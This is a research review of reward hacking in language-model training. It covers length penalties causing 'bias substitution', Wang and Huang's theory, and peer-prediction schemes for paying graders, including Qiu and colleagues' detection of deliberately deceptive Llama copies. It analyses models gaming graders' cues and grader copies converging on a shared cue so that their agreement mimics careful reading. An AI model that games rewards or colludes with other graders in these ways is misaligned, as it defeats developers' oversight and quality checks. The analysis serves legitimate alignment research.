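A model trained on rewards from a grader that relies on a cue learns to write more answers with that cue. Developers often respond by penalising the cue, but whether quality then improves depends on what else the grader rewards.

Suppose training can change a model by one unit in total, divided in any way between quality, length and confidence. A unit of quality raises the reward by 0.3, a unit of length by 0.5 and a unit of confidence by 0.4. The reward is highest when the whole unit goes to length. If a penalty cuts the reward for length to 0.1, the reward is highest when the whole unit goes to confidence, so quality still doesn't improve.

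| Change to the reward | Quality | Length | Confidence | Where the unit goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Length |
| Penalise length | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Confidence |
| Penalise both cues | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Quality |

Quality improves only when the reward for each cue is below 0.3. Raising the reward for quality above 0.5 would also work, but that requires a grader that is better at recognising quality.

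The whole unit of effort moves at once because each part of it adds the same reward. In practice, early improvements are usually easier than later ones. If each feature grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is proportional to the squares of the three rates, so quality gets 18% of the effort, length 50% and confidence 32%. Removing the reward for length entirely raises quality's share to 36% and confidence's to 64%. Quality now benefits from the fix, but nearly two-thirds of the freed effort goes to confidence.

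### The economics of unmeasured tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills on the tests. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks compete in this way when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. An employer can therefore encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. A length penalty takes the second approach by reducing the reward for long answers, but it fails when another shortcut is still rewarded more than quality.

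Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and who has no use for a careless job. The contractor will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how that effort is split between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all of it into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage. The closest equivalent in training is to keep the model near its original state, which makes sense only if it already writes careful answers.

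Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had done in 2020 with a related model. They assume that quality has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited and has diminishing returns. The model behaves as if aspect $i$ had the weight

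$$\tilde{w}_i = \theta r_i + (1-\theta)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the aspect's true value and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, which is zero for an aspect the evaluation doesn't cover. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real goal. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered aspects get less effort than they should (unless they would ideally get none), and that the result is worth less than the same effort could have achieved.

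The theorem doesn't quantify the loss. In an example with two equally valuable aspects and square-root returns, suppose the evaluation gives one aspect its true weight and gives the other none. At θ = 0.5, the covered aspect gets 80% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, but the total value is only 5% below the best possible. At θ = 0.9, it gets 99% of the effort and the loss is 23%. A developer would have to estimate θ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

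The theorem also doesn't prove that every finite evaluation leads to reward hacking. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as covering just one aspect of quality, but training on a score that gave every aspect its true weight would cause no distortion. The theorem assumes that the evaluation leaves something out, which is reasonable for real graders but isn't something it proves. A grader that covers every aspect can still cause distortion if it gives one too little weight, as the grader in the one-unit example did with quality.

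Wang and Huang propose predicting where distortion will appear with an index, $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, that developers could calculate before releasing a model. They conclude that a covered aspect gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, but this is not always true. If the evaluation in the example gives the covered aspect a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, its index at θ = 0.5 is 0.9, yet it still gets 76% of the effort. Whether an aspect gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other aspects.

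Wang and Huang also consider AI agents that use tools, where each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. The number of pairs grows from 45 with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. If evaluation resources grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects they cover falls towards zero. The claim that distortion must then keep growing is less secure, because the proof relies on a link between coverage and distortion that the earlier theorem doesn't supply. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable models will make their work harder to evaluate. They report no experiments.

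### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues tested whether penalising one cue shifts a real model towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps with GRPO. This method has the model write several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers. It was one of the five that marked down hedged answers in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Lamparth's team subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

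| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

For each TriviaQA question, the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Under the strongest penalty, the model's answers to ordinary prompts were 17% shorter than without a penalty. On TriviaQA, however, it was wrong much more often and stated slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% of the time, down from 72% (counting ties as half). Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where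 they started, so the penalty caused the change. The corresponding changes at the middle setting were too small to be clear.

Lamparth and colleagues call it *bias substitution* when penalising one cue leads a model to exploit another. A length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and the reward model already preferred answers without them. Other cues can take over too. The paper cites Miao and colleagues (2025), whose models drifted towards overcautious refusals when trained with a length penalty, although that study didn't compare them with unpenalised models on refusals. A length penalty might also encourage flattery, since flattering answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter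 than others. In their own training runs, however, the penalty didn't clearly change how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. The length penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, even if sounding confident earned the model no extra reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a simple length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained model earned more reward by sounding confident. A developer could do so by repeating the experiment with a reward model whose preference for unhedged answers had been removed. If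 accuracy fell just as far, that preference would not explain the loss.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalty also had little length inflation to correct, since training without it added only 12 tokens.

Controlling length can work better where length inflation is severe. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A reward that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But an LLM judge assigns that score, and it could favour some other cue that became more common.

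### Did the bias disappear or move?

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant cue changed other than the one the fix targeted.

| True quality | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
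| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The strongest penalty caused harmful substitution when true quality is measured by TriviaQA accuracy, but the same runs would count as neutral under MMLU accuracy, which barely moved. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a fall in confidence would also be "substitution", even if it made the answers more honest. A separate category covers fixes whose outcome depends on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias, such as those labelled by people or by an LLM.

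Developers usually check a fix by having the corrected grader score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In a simplified version of their proof, a grader scores each answer by adding its length, confidence and quality, each on a standard scale. The fix removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test answers.

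Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it starts from the answers the model already tends to write. If that model's longer answers contain more hedges, a reward for length also brings in hedges, and removing the reward takes them out again. In this simple setting, with a penalty of strength 1 for straying from the original model, the fix lowers length by one unit. It changes each other feature by the negative of that feature's correlation with length. Four starting models then give four outcomes:

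| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The grader, the fix and the test answers are identical in every row, so the test gives the same result each time. It contains no information about the model the developer will train, and adding more test answers or checking them for more cues doesn't supply any. If the test answers come from the starting model, a developer can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers the reward favours. That estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers the starting model rarely writes.

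Fixed tests are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that compared ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the results of using them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a model. A fixed test can therefore help a developer reject poor graders, but it can't confirm that a particular fix worked.

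### Published fixes under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections. A small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models was used to select the highest-scoring one, with and without a correction. One correction subtracts an estimated length effect from each score. On a set of general requests, it cut the average correlation between reward and length, ignoring signs, from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure mixes answers to different prompts, while the selection is among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, this average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative, meaning that shorter answers tended to score higher after the correction.

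In comparisons that adjusted for length, the answers chosen after the correction did slightly worse than the original choices for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for the fifth. On arithmetic problems, the AllenAI reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' subtraction of a length direction, improved the choices on general requests for four of the five reward models but worsened them for the AllenAI model. Three of the researchers had helped develop this second correction, and they used the first without tuning it to each reward model.

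They then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came only from the new tests. Another 12 reported better results from the trained or selected answers but did not measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the fix's effect on the quality of trained or selected answers. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to confirm that its fix had worked, though some of the fixes may well have. None measured confidence in the answers that the trained model produced.

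### Checking the trained model's own answers

The remedy is to train one model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting models from different families. They prove that the changes in true quality and in every relevant cue are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but the changes are difficult to measure.

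Developers should also report how much a fix changes the spread of the scores. If it halves every score difference, the grader ranks all answers as before, but the penalty for moving away from the original model doubles relative to the reward. Training then changes the model less, which could be mistaken for an effect of removing the bias. If quality falls, testing the fix at several lower strengths can show whether it was too strong. If no strength improves quality, the fix is probably removing useful information along with the bias.

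Testing small models takes little computation. Each of the paper's experiments ran on a single rented graphics processor or through a provider's interface. Testing two starting models with and without a fix, using four random seeds for each combination, would take 16 training runs. Selecting the best of 64 answers requires no training, and the retest of published corrections needed about 84,000 answers for its final evaluation. But selection is a rougher check because it can only choose among answers the starting model already writes.

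Measuring true quality is likely to be the greater expense. TriviaQA has an answer key, but developers use learned graders mainly for tasks without one, where measuring quality takes people or an independent judge. A judge too similar to the training grader can be misled along with it, as in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

Tracking more cues makes it easier to find a bias that has shifted from one cue to another, but it also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three cues and 40% with ten. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to miss a shift.

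Even a long list of cues includes only those someone thought of. The paper cites a separate audit of the Skywork reward model used in the training experiment. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed both.

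## Can graders be paid for effort when nobody knows the right answer?

The checks in the last section all depend on measuring true quality, which takes a lot of work when there is no answer key. Peer prediction is meant to avoid that measurement by paying graders according to how their verdicts relate to other graders' verdicts on the same items, so the payer doesn't need to know the right answer. Economists and computer scientists designed these schemes for people, such as students who mark each other's essays. For an AI grader, the payment would be a training reward and the effort would be computation.

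Careful readers of the same essay tend to reach matching verdicts because they are all learning about its quality, and the schemes rely on this. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Their scheme, unlike most later ones, required the payer to know in advance how graders' opinions are related.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two graders 1 each when they give the same verdict and nothing when they differ. Suppose the verdicts are yes or no, half of the items deserve a yes, and a careful grader is right 80% of the time. If two careful graders make their mistakes independently, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If careful reading takes effort worth 0.1 per item, each grader averages 0.58 per item after subtracting that effort.

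A grader who guesses while the other reads will agree with the other half the time and earn 0.50. Each grader therefore does better by reading, as long as the other reads too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither grader can gain by changing alone. But both could do much better by saying yes to everything, which earns them 1 each with no effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, addressed this problem by paying only for agreement beyond chance. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain how the rule works. Each grader judges several items, and the payer secretly picks one that both have judged as the bonus item. Agreement on it earns 1. The payer then takes one grader's verdict on a second item and the other's verdict on a third, and subtracts 1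 if those two match. The expected payment is

$$P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

Two graders who always say yes match on both shared and unrelated items, so they earn nothing. Any grader whose verdicts don't depend on the item also earns nothing. Careful graders match on 68% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.18, or 0.08 after subtracting 0.10 for effort.

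Now suppose both graders can see a cue without effort, such as whether an answer uses headings, and half of the items have it. If both say yes exactly when they see headings, they agree on every shared item but on only half of the unrelated pairs.

| What both graders do | Agree on the same item | Net pay for agreement | Net pay for agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
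| Guess at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Report the shared cue | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Correcting for chance makes careful reading pay better than guessing or always giving the same answer, but following the cue still pays about six times as much as careful reading. Raising the payment doesn't remove the advantage of following the cue. If the payer doubles it, careful graders earn 0.26 and cue-followers earn 1.

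If the cue is correlated with quality, careful reading may not be an equilibrium. A cue that is right 67% of the time, like length in the earlier example, agrees with a careful grader's verdict 60.2% of the time. A grader who follows the cue while the other reads earns 0.102 beyond chance, compared with 0.08 for reading. At the original payment, careful reading is an equilibrium only if the cue is right less than about 63% of the time. Doubling the payment does help here, because reading then earns 0.26 and following the cue earns 0.204. But both graders would still be better off if they both followed the cue.

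Grading on a scale creates another difficulty. Shnayder and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no verdicts, careful graders maximise their pay by reporting what they found if their verdicts are positively correlated and they know nothing else about the items, though they would earn the same if both swapped yes and no. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 also has reason to expect a 2 from someone else. Both can then earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they would otherwise give a 1 or a 2. In 325,523 student assessments from 17 online courses, the condition that rules this out held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none with four or five.

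Shnayder and colleagues solve this by counting two marks as a match whenever seeing one makes the other more likely. Under that rule, no strategy earns more than honest reporting. The rule could suit LLM judges that give marks from 1 to 10, but it doesn't prevent graders from coordinating on a cue.

### Why no scheme of this kind can guarantee careful grading

A more elaborate formula might seem able to make careful reading pay best. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that none can guarantee this under the following assumptions:

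- Payments depend only on what the graders report. The reports may include forecasts of other graders' verdicts as well as the graders' own.
- The scheme has to work without prior knowledge of how the verdicts are distributed, and for any group of three or more graders.
- Graders can observe at least two things about each item, and the scheme could get them to report either one honestly.
- Careful reading takes effort, while the cue takes none.

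The proof starts with any pattern of verdicts that the scheme can elicit, such as graders who say yes half the time and agree on 68% of items. Careful reading could produce this pattern, but so could a slightly ambiguous cue, such as whether an answer looks well organised, on which graders sometimes disagree. The payer would receive the same reports in both cases and would have to pay the same amount. Careful graders would be worse off by the effort they had spent, so every grader would prefer to follow the cue.

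By the theorem, such a setting exists for every scheme, but not every setting is like this. In the example, when half of the items have a cue, following it pays less than careful reading if graders agree about the cue less than 58% of the time. Following a perfectly clear cue also pays less if only 3% of items have it, because two graders who follow it would agree 94% of the time by chance. Careful grading pays best when no cue that takes no effort to spot is clear and common enough to pay as much. The payer can't confirm from the verdicts alone that no such cue exists.

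The theorem also doesn't predict which equilibrium people will reach. Gao and colleagues call the experimental evidence mixed, because participants mostly reported truthfully in three studies but coordinated on uninformative answers in another. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the studies without such coordination offered many possible answers, which made coordinating harder.

A payer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. Gao and colleagues recommend trusted checks on some items, so that payment no longer depends only on the graders' reports. The payer could also use knowledge of the cue.

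### Paying only for what the cue doesn't reveal

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, propose paying for information beyond what a low-effort signal provides. In the headings example, the payer would group the items by whether they have headings and correct for chance agreement within each group, so the bonus item and the two comparison items would either all have headings or all lack them. Graders who judge only by headings give the same verdict to every item in a group, so they agree as often on different items as on the same one and earn nothing.

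Careful graders still earn 0.18 if headings are unrelated to quality, or 0.08 after subtracting effort. They earn less if the cue is informative, because the items in a group are then more alike and careful graders agree more often by chance. If the cue is right with probability $q$, they earn $0.72\,q(1-q)$ before subtracting effort.

| How often the cue is right | Careful graders' payment | After effort | Cue-followers |
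|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 67% | 0.159 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.115 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.065 | −0.035 | 0 |

With the 67% cue, careful reading is an equilibrium again, because a grader who switches to the cue earns nothing instead of 0.059. With a cue above about 83%, the payment no longer covers the effort of reading carefully. The payer can fix that by raising the payment, which now helps because graders who follow the cue still earn nothing. With a 90% cue, the payment has to be at least 54% higher.

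Kong and Schoenebeck's example shows how large the increase may need to be. Ten reviewers judge an essay's length, writing and quality. The writing is good in 80% of good essays and bad in 80% of bad ones. Length is easy to see and unrelated to quality. A reviewer's impression of the writing is right 90% of the time, but even a careful judgment of quality is right only 70% of the time. If the scheme pays for all shared information equally, a reviewer who checks only length and writing earns almost 99% as much as one who also judges quality.

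Once the scheme removes what another reviewer's report on length and writing already reveals, a reviewer who judges quality provides 0.0115 nats of information, 2.8 times the 0.0041 nats from one who stops at the writing. (Stopping there still earns something because the other reviewer's impression of the writing is imperfect.) Both amounts are tiny. To make careful reading worthwhile for the two reviewers who find it easiest, the payer has to set a rate of about 424 per nat for quality, compared with 0.56 for writing. At that rate, an error of 0.001 nats in the estimated information changes a payment by 0.42, when the reviewers' effort is worth 5. The other eight reviewers find judging both writing and quality twice as hard. At these rates, the payment wouldn't cover the effort of any kind of reading, so they would do best not to review.

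Kong and Schoenebeck assume that a careful reader can also tell what a hasty one would say, so they ask reviewers for their own verdict and, optionally, the verdict a quick look would give. A group of reviewers could collude by reporting the real cue as their careful verdict and random noise as their quick one. Correcting for the noise would then remove nothing, and in the headings example the group would again earn 0.50.

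Developers of AI graders can avoid this problem by measuring length or formatting with a program. Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest getting the low-effort signal from people who have only 15 seconds to grade, or from machine learning. A judge that gives its verdict without reasoning could also supply this signal, as could the simple predictors that Chen and colleagues trained on surface features.

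The scheme is still vulnerable to any cue missing from the payer's list. If it corrects for headings but both graders follow a confident tone, which half of the answers in each group have, they earn 0.50 as before. Graders can even use the topic as a cue. If most mathematics answers in a batch are right and most history answers are wrong, graders can agree beyond chance by basing their grades on the subject.

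Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a version that learns the cheap signals from the reports. It groups similar sets of verdicts and treats a set as cheaper if careful graders say they could also have produced it. But their analysis requires infinitely many tasks, and someone has to report the cue before the scheme can correct for it. They warn that graders could collude on something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call the proposal "a partial solution". Their own scheme handles continuous scores and needs far fewer tasks than some earlier ones, but it does not address cheap signals.

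### Scoring written reviews

These rules only work with verdicts from a short list, or at least simple numbers. Written reviews contain much more information, but two careful reviewers almost never write the same words. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, solved this by using a language model to measure how well one review predicts another. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the second review when given the first.

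A shallow review can also help predict a careful one, since both will mention the paper's subject. Lu and colleagues therefore used an idea from Kong and Schoenebeck and gave the model the paper's abstract as well, so that repeating the abstract added little to a review's score. They also had a language model rewrite every review in a standard format, to keep shared style from raising the score.

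They tested the method on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. In 500 trials, they replaced one human review with a review by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then measured how much the score fell. The two versions of the score have different scales, so the table divides each average fall by its standard deviation.

| Replacement review | Fall without the abstract | Fall with the abstract |
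|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Including the abstract made the score much better at separating human reviews from GPT-4's. Lu and colleagues report that the differences were roughly normally distributed, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's in about 56% of trials without the abstract and 64% with it. Such a score can reward effort on average over many reviews, but it is too noisy to be a good basis for judging a single review.

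The experiment assumed that human reviews were better and required more effort. The review to be predicted was always written by a person, so GPT-4 may have lost points for raising different concerns from human reviewers rather than for being superficial. The abstract covers only one shortcut, so a reviewer who reads just the introduction could still earn credit for whatever the introduction adds to the abstract. Lu and colleagues did not test reviewers who were trying to manipulate the score.

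### Peer prediction for evaluating and training models

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models' answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts each answer with and without seeing one of the others. Answer $s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

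for each other answer $t$. If the expert gives $A_t$ a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own and 1 in 100 after reading $A_s$, then $A_s$ earns ln 10, or 2.3. The expert never has to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using an answer key. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters, although the expert had only 135 million.

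Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. LLM judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. They explain that a strong expert can predict much of an answer by itself, so another model's answer adds little. A weak expert depends more on the other answer, so a helpful one earns a larger reward and a misleading one a larger penalty.

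A weak expert isn't always better, though. When Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The lowest figure came from a 3-billion-parameter expert scoring a model about twice its size, and the highest from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring a much smaller model.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting errors. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 when it had 3 billion and −0.16 when it had 7 billion, so with the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. An LLM judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24 in the same test.

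Averaging over whole subjects gave stronger correlations between score and accuracy, but they ranged from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it means the method still needs some correct answers.

### What the 2026 results leave open about collusion

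Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Their theorem assumes that each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. Gao and colleagues showed that this assumption is crucial. If the models can also see a shared cue, reporting it may earn them a higher reward than answering honestly. With the numbers from the first example and a logarithmic score, two careful graders would earn about 0.10 bits per item before any deduction for effort, while two who reported the shared cue would earn 1 bit.

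The paper says its theorems cover models that deceive alone and that collusion needs further research. Its first results on collusion come from groups of four Llama models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model in the group was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, although results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

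Similarity to the majority doesn't explain all of the method's success. In another test, the group contained an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different developers, and weak experts still did well. But none of the experiments let models choose how much effort to spend, or gave them an easy cue to coordinate on. The results are about false answers and don't show whether peer prediction would make a grader read carefully.

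### Do similar graders share cues without agreeing to?

Students who want to grade by length have to expect their classmates to do the same, but copies of one language model can agree without that expectation because they have learned to respond to the same features. The deceptive Llama models in the four-model experiment didn't communicate, but having the same network and similar instructions was enough for their answers to support one another when there were at least two of them.

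Models from different developers can also rely on the same cues. Fein and colleagues tested reward models from several developers and found that they shared a preference for unhedged answers. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, three language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors on criteria with several levels. A payer who treated that agreement as evidence of careful grading would have rewarded those errors.

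Training could strengthen graders' reliance on a shared cue without any intention to collude. Suppose many copies of a grader receive a reward for agreement beyond chance, and each follows the headings cue on a fraction $x$ of items and reads the rest carefully. Each method produces extra agreement only with copies using the same method. If headings are unrelated to quality, following the cue therefore earns $0.5x$ on average, and careful reading earns $0.18(1-x) - 0.1$. These are equal when $x$ is about 12%. Training moves copies that start below that level toward careful reading and copies that start above it toward the cue, whose reward grows as more verdicts follow it. Increasing the reward for agreement raises the tipping point, but never above 26%.

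After correcting for the cue, following headings earns nothing, and careful reading is worth the effort as long as the copies follow the cue on less than 44% of items. Quadrupling the payment raises that limit to 86%. However, the developer has to know about the cue to correct for it, and can't learn about it from the graders' verdicts, because agreement from a shared cue can look exactly like agreement from careful reading. Using graders from different developers reduces the problem only for cues the graders don't share.

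## How much checking makes careful grading worthwhile?

A trusted check compares a grader's verdict with one from a reliable source, such as a teaching assistant, an expert or a program that runs code. It can distinguish careful reading from reliance on a shared cue, which agreement between graders cannot do. Trusted verdicts are expensive, so whoever pays for the grading wants to buy as few as possible.

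Gao and colleagues proved that peer comparison alone can't guarantee careful grading. They also analysed a scheme that uses trusted checks. The payer checks an item with probability $p$, and the grader earns $W$ if the two verdicts match. If the item isn't checked, the grader gets a flat sum. This sum doesn't depend on the verdict, so it can make the job worth accepting but doesn't affect how carefully the grader works.

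In the last section's example, careful reading takes effort worth 0.1 and is right 80% of the time. Suppose the trusted source is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently. The two verdicts match when both are right (72%) or both are wrong (2%), which is 74% in total. The cue that is right 67% of the time matches the trusted verdict 63.6% of the time. Reading therefore adds 10.4 percentage points, and it is worth the effort if

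$$p \times W \times 0.104 \ge 0.1, \quad\text{or}\quad p \times W \ge 0.96$$

A payer who offers 10 for a match has to check 9.6% of items, and one who offers 100 has to check just under 1%. This calculation assumes that graders care only about their average pay. People may dislike gambling on a larger but less likely reward, and a teacher can give only a limited number of marks.

### Why peer comparison increases the number of checks

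If the payer rewards agreement with another grader on unchecked items instead of paying a flat sum for them, the trusted checks also have to outweigh the advantage this gives graders who share a cue. Those graders always agree, while the careful graders in the example agree on only 68% of items.

Suppose a match with the trusted verdict earns 10 and agreement with a peer on an unchecked item earns $V$. Careful graders do at least as well as a group that follows the cue if

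$$10p \times 0.104 - 0.1 \ge (1-p) \times 0.32\,V$$

| Payment for an unchecked item | Share of items to check |
|---|---|
| Flat sum | 9.6% |
| 1 for agreeing with a peer | 31% |
| 10 for agreeing with a peer | 78% |

Subtracting chance agreement wouldn't change these figures if both groups say yes half the time. The flat sum also gives a stronger guarantee, because reading is each grader's best choice whatever the others do.

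Gao and colleagues prove that the flat-sum scheme needs no more checks than any peer comparison scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the verdicts. The proof covers settings where, without checks, following the cue would earn graders more than careful reading, even if reading took no effort. It counts only checks, not the cost of rewards, so it suits marks and points better than money. Peer comparison can still save checks if it starts from trusted verdicts. The paper describes a separate proposal with layers of graders, in which trusted graders check the top layer and each lower layer earns rewards through peer comparison. Graders have to know which layer they are in.

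### Which items to check

The payer can lower the $p \times W$ needed by checking cases where the cue is right only half the time. Following the cue then matches the trusted verdict 50% of the time, while reading still matches it 74% of the time, so $p \times W$ only has to reach 0.42.

To choose such items, the payer has to know in advance where the cue misleads, which is possible when the answers are already known. For new items, the payer can instead adjust the payment after the check, paying $0.79W$ if the grader matches a trusted verdict that agrees with the cue and $1.37W$ if the grader matches one that contradicts it. A grader who always follows the cue or always reverses it then earns $0.5W$ on average. A grader who reads carefully earns $0.73W$, so a $p \times W$ of 0.44 is enough to make careful reading worthwhile.

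Checking only items where the cue misleads would reward graders for reversing the cue. A grader who did so would be right on every checked item and match the trusted verdict 90% of the time, compared with 74% for a careful reader. If longer answers are usually better, for example, graders would learn to pick the shorter one. RewardBench's length control creates a milder version of this problem because it left the shorter answer correct more often.

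### Trusted checks in a large class

*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of using a similar scheme in a university course with about 70 students. The students wrote weekly essays of about 300 words and reviewed each other's work. Each student started under supervision, and a teaching assistant marked all of their reviews. Those who reviewed well became independent and received full marks for every review unless an assistant checked it.

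The assistants checked a random sample of essays and every essay with a mark of at least 80%, so that reviewers couldn't avoid work by giving everyone a high mark. When they found a poor review, they could go back and grade the student's earlier reviews. Unchecked reviews earned full marks, so a check could only lower a student's marks, and grading earlier reviews increased how much a student could lose.

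Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones. This suggests that the course promoted the right people, but it doesn't prove that the checks made them careful, because students had to review well to become independent and the course had no comparison group without checks. In the first year, when promotion was easier, many unreliable reviewers became independent, and checks and appeals later returned many of them to supervision.

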